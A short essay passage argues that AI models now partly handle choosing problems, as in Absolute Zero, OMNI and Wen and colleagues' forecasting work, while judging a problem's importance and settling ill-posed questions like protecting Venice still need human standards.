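Developers are now training models to select problems too, so "selection of problems to solve" no longer belongs entirely on the human side of Roitblat's list. *Absolute Zero* trains a model to write suitable exercises, *OMNI* uses one to pick out interesting tasks, and Wen and colleagues trained one to forecast which ideas will work. But people supplied each system's standard for a good problem. Importance is harder to turn into a reward than difficulty, which a computer can measure by counting successes. A problem's importance may take decades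 to become clear, and a substitute such as citations would encourage a model to propose fashionable work.

Roitblat also mentions problems that have no agreed formulation, such as whether to protect Venice by raising the city or by building barriers at the entrance to the lagoon. A language model can suggest both options and may well mention the effect on fishing boats. But neither the model nor a human consultant can work out from the engineering alone which losses the city should accept, so the consultant would have to ask the Venetians.
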